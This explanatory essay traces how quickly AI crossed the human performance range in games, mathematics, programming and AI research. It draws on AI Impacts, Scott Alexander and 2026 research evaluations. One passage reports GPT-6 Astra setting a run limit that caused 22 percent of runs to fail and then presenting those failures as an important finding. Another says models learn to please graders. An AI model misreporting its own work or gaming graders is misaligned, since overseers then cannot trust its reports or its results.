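In 2015 the research group AI Impacts began collecting the times AI had taken to cross the human range. Its *The range of human intelligence* reported that AI took about 40 years to go from the level of a fair amateur to that of the world champion in chess, and about 25 years to cross the range in Go. Draughts also took about 40 years. A program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another beat one of the highest-rated players ever in 1994.

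The group's later estimates are longer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program was rated at about 800, the level of a beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The crossing therefore took 49 years, although the 1957 rating comes from an unsourced diagram.

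Over those 49 years, the best program gained about 43 rating points a year. Over the next 14, it gained about 47 a year, reaching 3,558 in 2020. Programs earn their highest ratings mostly against other programs, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, chess programs seem to have passed the best humans without slowing down or speeding up.

AI took more than thirty years to cross the human range in Go, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Korzekwa (2020) puts the time for the video game StarCraft at about 21 years.

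AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which a person or program has five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people got a median of 19 percent wrong. A program got 15.3 percent wrong in 2012, and by 2015 another had reached 4.5 percent, ahead of a practised researcher's 5.1 percent. But hardly anyone trains seriously at labelling pictures, whereas chess champions are the best of many millions of players, so these results may not include the top of the human range.

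These times also depend on whom we count as weak. A commenter on Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, pointed out that a chess beginner differs from a champion mostly in practice. If we compared only people who had trained hard for years, the range would be narrower and AI would have crossed it faster. For many tasks nobody can time the crossing, because developers tested some programs only against experts (*AI Performance on Human Tasks*).

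*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, starts counting when a chess program first reached a low human level, and so finds that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best existing chess program after about four hours of playing against itself, and the discussion allows that those few hours may be a better guide to future AI. Most of the decades went into finding a good method and waiting for faster computers. Once developers have a method that works for most cognitive work, AI's progress might be closer to the shorter time.

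### Why the crossings took so long

Many people who expected AI to cross the human range quickly reasoned from how similar human brains are, as in Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks this inference is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest of them might wrongly expect it to be racing along soon.

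But a slow rocket car may have a broken fuel tank. A mechanic can fix it in an afternoon because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car, and the home-made car contains none of it. People may likewise differ in intelligence because harmful mutations have damaged the same design to different degrees. Those differences would exist however hard it was to improve the design, so we can't use them to predict whether AI will cross the human range quickly or slowly. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI did not quickly surpass living people after it surpassed dead ones.

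Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw Grace's data. He tried several ways to reconcile the two on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in August 2017. Mutations might explain why people differ, but he didn't see why the difference between a mouse and an average person wouldn't still be far larger than that between an average person and Einstein.

Perhaps human brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a girl who needs a calculator but whose powerful gaming computer can run only Minecraft, so she has to build one out of the game's blocks. If weak players think about chess in that roundabout way, they may play almost as badly as possible despite having remarkable brains. He saw driving as a problem for this explanation, because it uses eyesight and coordination that evolution did select for, yet self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst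 and the best human drivers.

Or AI might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had excellent reflexes but coped badly with ice. Alexander found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often. Several readers replied that people only compare themselves with computers at tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. That explains why the average so often falls there but, as another reader noted, not why AI takes decades to cross the human range.

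Alexander's remaining idea was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even small relative differences between people are large in absolute terms. On an imaginary scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years and the village idiot seven and a half years later, but would then take about 37 more years to match Einstein. He thought this fitted the data, but he was uneasy because, if evolution added so much intelligence so quickly, intelligence might be easy to scale up past some point, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. AI could therefore cross the human range slowly even if intelligence rose steeply during human evolution.

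Chess has a more ordinary explanation. Early programs searched possible sequences of moves, and even with good shortcuts, each further move multiplied the work by about six. If computers double in speed every two years, programs can look one move further ahead about every five years. Exponential growth in computing therefore produced only slow, steady growth in skill.

Grace estimated that each doubling of computing power added 30 to 60 points to a chess program's rating, so the 2,100 points from beginner to champion would take 35 to 70 doublings if better programs contributed nothing. She guessed that doubling the size of a human brain might add 300 points, so seven doublings would be enough. An AI that scaled like that would cross the range much faster than chess programs did. But her guess depends on the correlation between brain size and ability among living people, which gives absurd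 results when applied to chimpanzees.

### Mathematics, programming and research

AI has crossed the human range much faster in recent years. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a large test of competition mathematics. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent. The best AI model scored about 7 percent. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 percent on a sample of the problems in September 2024.

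The olympiad itself is much harder. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four of its six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took up to three days on some. A year later, systems from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five within the contestants' time limit, enough for gold. AFP reported that in July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

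Once AI gets a perfect score on a test, we need harder problems to see whether it has gone further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

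In about four and a half years, AI therefore went from the level of a reluctant student to producing a proof that the best mathematicians had failed to find, without any obvious slowdown near the top. Alpöge guided the approach, although he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is stronger evidence that AI can find arguments people can't than that it can do a mathematician's whole job alone.

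AI crossed the human range even faster in contest programming. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked in the bottom 5 percent on Codeforces, a competition website. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, the leading university contest, where the best human team solved 11.

AI has also improved quickly at choosing experiments, a skill that matters for takeoff because AI developers need it to improve AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as curating training data. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

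They compared how quickly models and experts reached the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. GPT-4 was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

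Jaffe and Sherburn did not test any weak researchers. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. If a weak researcher is a tenth as efficient as the experts, AI reached that level around the middle of 2025 and caught up with the experts about a year later.

Near human level, models' efficiency began to improve faster, and they got much quicker at reaching results that experts could reach. The quality of their final results kept improving at the old pace, with scores relative to the experts' doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. Those scores show no ceiling, but their growth is much slower than the three-month doubling.

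The crossings so far look roughly like this:

| Task | From weak to best human | Years | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | 49 | about as fast as before |
| Go | before 1987–2017 | over 30 | large gains within months |
| StarCraft | 1998–2018 | about 21 | not established |
| Labelling images | 2012–2015 | 3 | slower |
| Mathematics | 2022–2026 | about 4½ | too early to say |
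| Contest programming | 2023–2025 | 2½ | contest score already at its maximum |
| Choosing AI experiments | 2025–2026 | about 1 | too early to say |

Recent crossings took much less time, but partly because developers now increase their inputs much faster. If computers doubled in speed every two years, chess took about 25 doublings. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Crox estimated, AI gets about 3.4 doublings a year, so mathematics took about 15. Mathematics therefore took about one-eleventh as long as chess, but more than half as many doublings. Counting better chess programs as well as faster computers might double the chess figure, so the human range may really be narrower in mathematics than in chess. Even so, 15 doublings is a large increase, more than 30,000-fold.

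Slower progress in image labelling is probably weak evidence about intelligence, because a program that already makes few errors has little room to improve. Some of the remaining errors come from pictures that people labelled wrongly.

### Where AI still falls short

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the output by the standard they would apply to an employee. In October, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

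A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

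These tests slightly understate what AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. If testers keep dropping the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always seem to fail at real work. But most of the remaining failures are too basic to be explained by the choice of tasks.

AI also has trouble inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently invented and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique.

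Jaffe and Sherburn likewise found no completely new idea among 540 of the models' submissions. But they found none among the human experts' submissions either, so this doesn't show that models are less inventive than people working under the same limits. Humans had a clearer advantage in judging results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

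Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls this mixture "Jagged AGI", meaning AI that is nearly as good as most experts at most computer work but falls well behind in places. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes his request that Fable 5.2 recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, which he thinks would have taken people months to produce. But the first version was joyless and the second childish, and the model identified neither problem until he complained.

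### Human level as a period

AI's abilities are so uneven that there won't be a single moment when it passes human level. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 2006 and at contest programming in 2025, but they still haven't passed a competent designer at making a clear graphic. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if skills develop at different rates, an AI that has every human skill will be far beyond people in many of them. Much of a takeoff will therefore have happened before AI gains the last human skill.

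Grace also distinguishes AI that can match a person at any price from AI that can do so for a person's wage. The second might arrive years after the first. In choosing experiments, however, AI was already much cheaper than experts when it caught up with them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, and an expert's cost $9,123.

Unevenness can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a piece of work has to meet ten criteria, and an AI meets each one independently 82 percent of the time. It meets all ten only 14 percent of the time, so an employer would reject most of its work. At 93 percent per criterion, about half the work is acceptable, and at 99 percent, about 90 percent is. Real criteria aren't independent, but an employer might still see AI go from nearly useless to reliable within a year or two while each skill improved gradually.

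Leading models also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Different companies' models may therefore surpass people at the same job in different years.

### The limit of imitation

Language models begin by imitating what people wrote, including their mistakes, so some of the weak areas could last for a reason unrelated to evolution. A model that perfectly imitated an average chess player would play average chess, however large it was. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* links the inconsistency of language models to their training to mimic human language.

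A model that imitates people can do somewhat better than they do, because different people make different mistakes. If 11 people each answer a question correctly 70 percent of the time, independently, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games by players rated at most 1,000 and got it to play at about 1,500 by having it choose its most likely moves. But favoring the most common answer doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, or when nobody knows the answer, such as how to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

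Training on outcomes that a computer can check gets past this limit. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the successful approaches more likely. This can work even if the model rarely succeeds at first. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 47 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training can then turn an approach the model rarely used into one it uses regularly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training alone had raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent.

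Go shows most clearly how far AI can surpass human players. In 2017 DeepMind compared a network trained to predict professional players' moves with one that had learned only by playing itself. The first network predicted professionals' moves better, but within a day the self-taught network was the stronger player. The finished version of the self-taught network won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points.

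AI has gone furthest beyond people in contest programming, proofs in Lean and games, where results are easy to check. It is much harder to check whether a research plan was wise or a graphic is clear. Developers can ask people to grade such work, but then the model learns to please the graders, who may not recognise anything much better than they could do themselves. Developers can also ask another AI to grade it, but models that prefer their own output to better human work are poor judges.

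To estimate roughly how much a clear score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of their problems. Models received no scores during the work and didn't know exactly how their submissions would be graded. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so they might also have done worse without them. Without scores, both models built their own tests, and the newer model's were better. If models keep getting better at building tests, fewer kinds of work will remain hard to check.

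### What results above human level rule out

There is no ceiling at human level on what any mind can do in chess, Go or finding mathematical proofs. In chess, there is no ceiling slightly above human level either, since the highest-rated human ever could expect to score only about two points in a hundred games against the best program of 2020. It is too early to say how far AI will surpass people in mathematics, but nothing so far suggests that it has stopped improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 also scored higher on Epoch's general index than the earlier trend predicted.

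These results don't rule out a ceiling on brains or on what evolution will produce, or limits that come from the task itself. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores, so no forecaster could get the average error below about 0.21 on their scale. Guessing that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.61, and the best models had closed about half the distance from there to 0.21. This limit applies to any mind, but it depends on how noisy the experiments are, and there is no reason for it to coincide with human ability.

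Alexander once thought that AI might match an average person one day and Einstein the next, but the evidence also counts against a rise that steep. No crossing in the table took less than about a year, and AI has spent several years being better than most people at some kinds of office work and worse at others. But people did most of the AI research during those years. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, its estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because their problems are small and easy to score.

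Imitation could still impose a ceiling on work that is hard to check. If it does, models should improve at that work until they are about as good as experienced staff and then stall, while they keep improving at mathematics and programming. Epoch's results can't yet test this, because the best average on its tasks is still below the level where the stall should begin. That average rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November.
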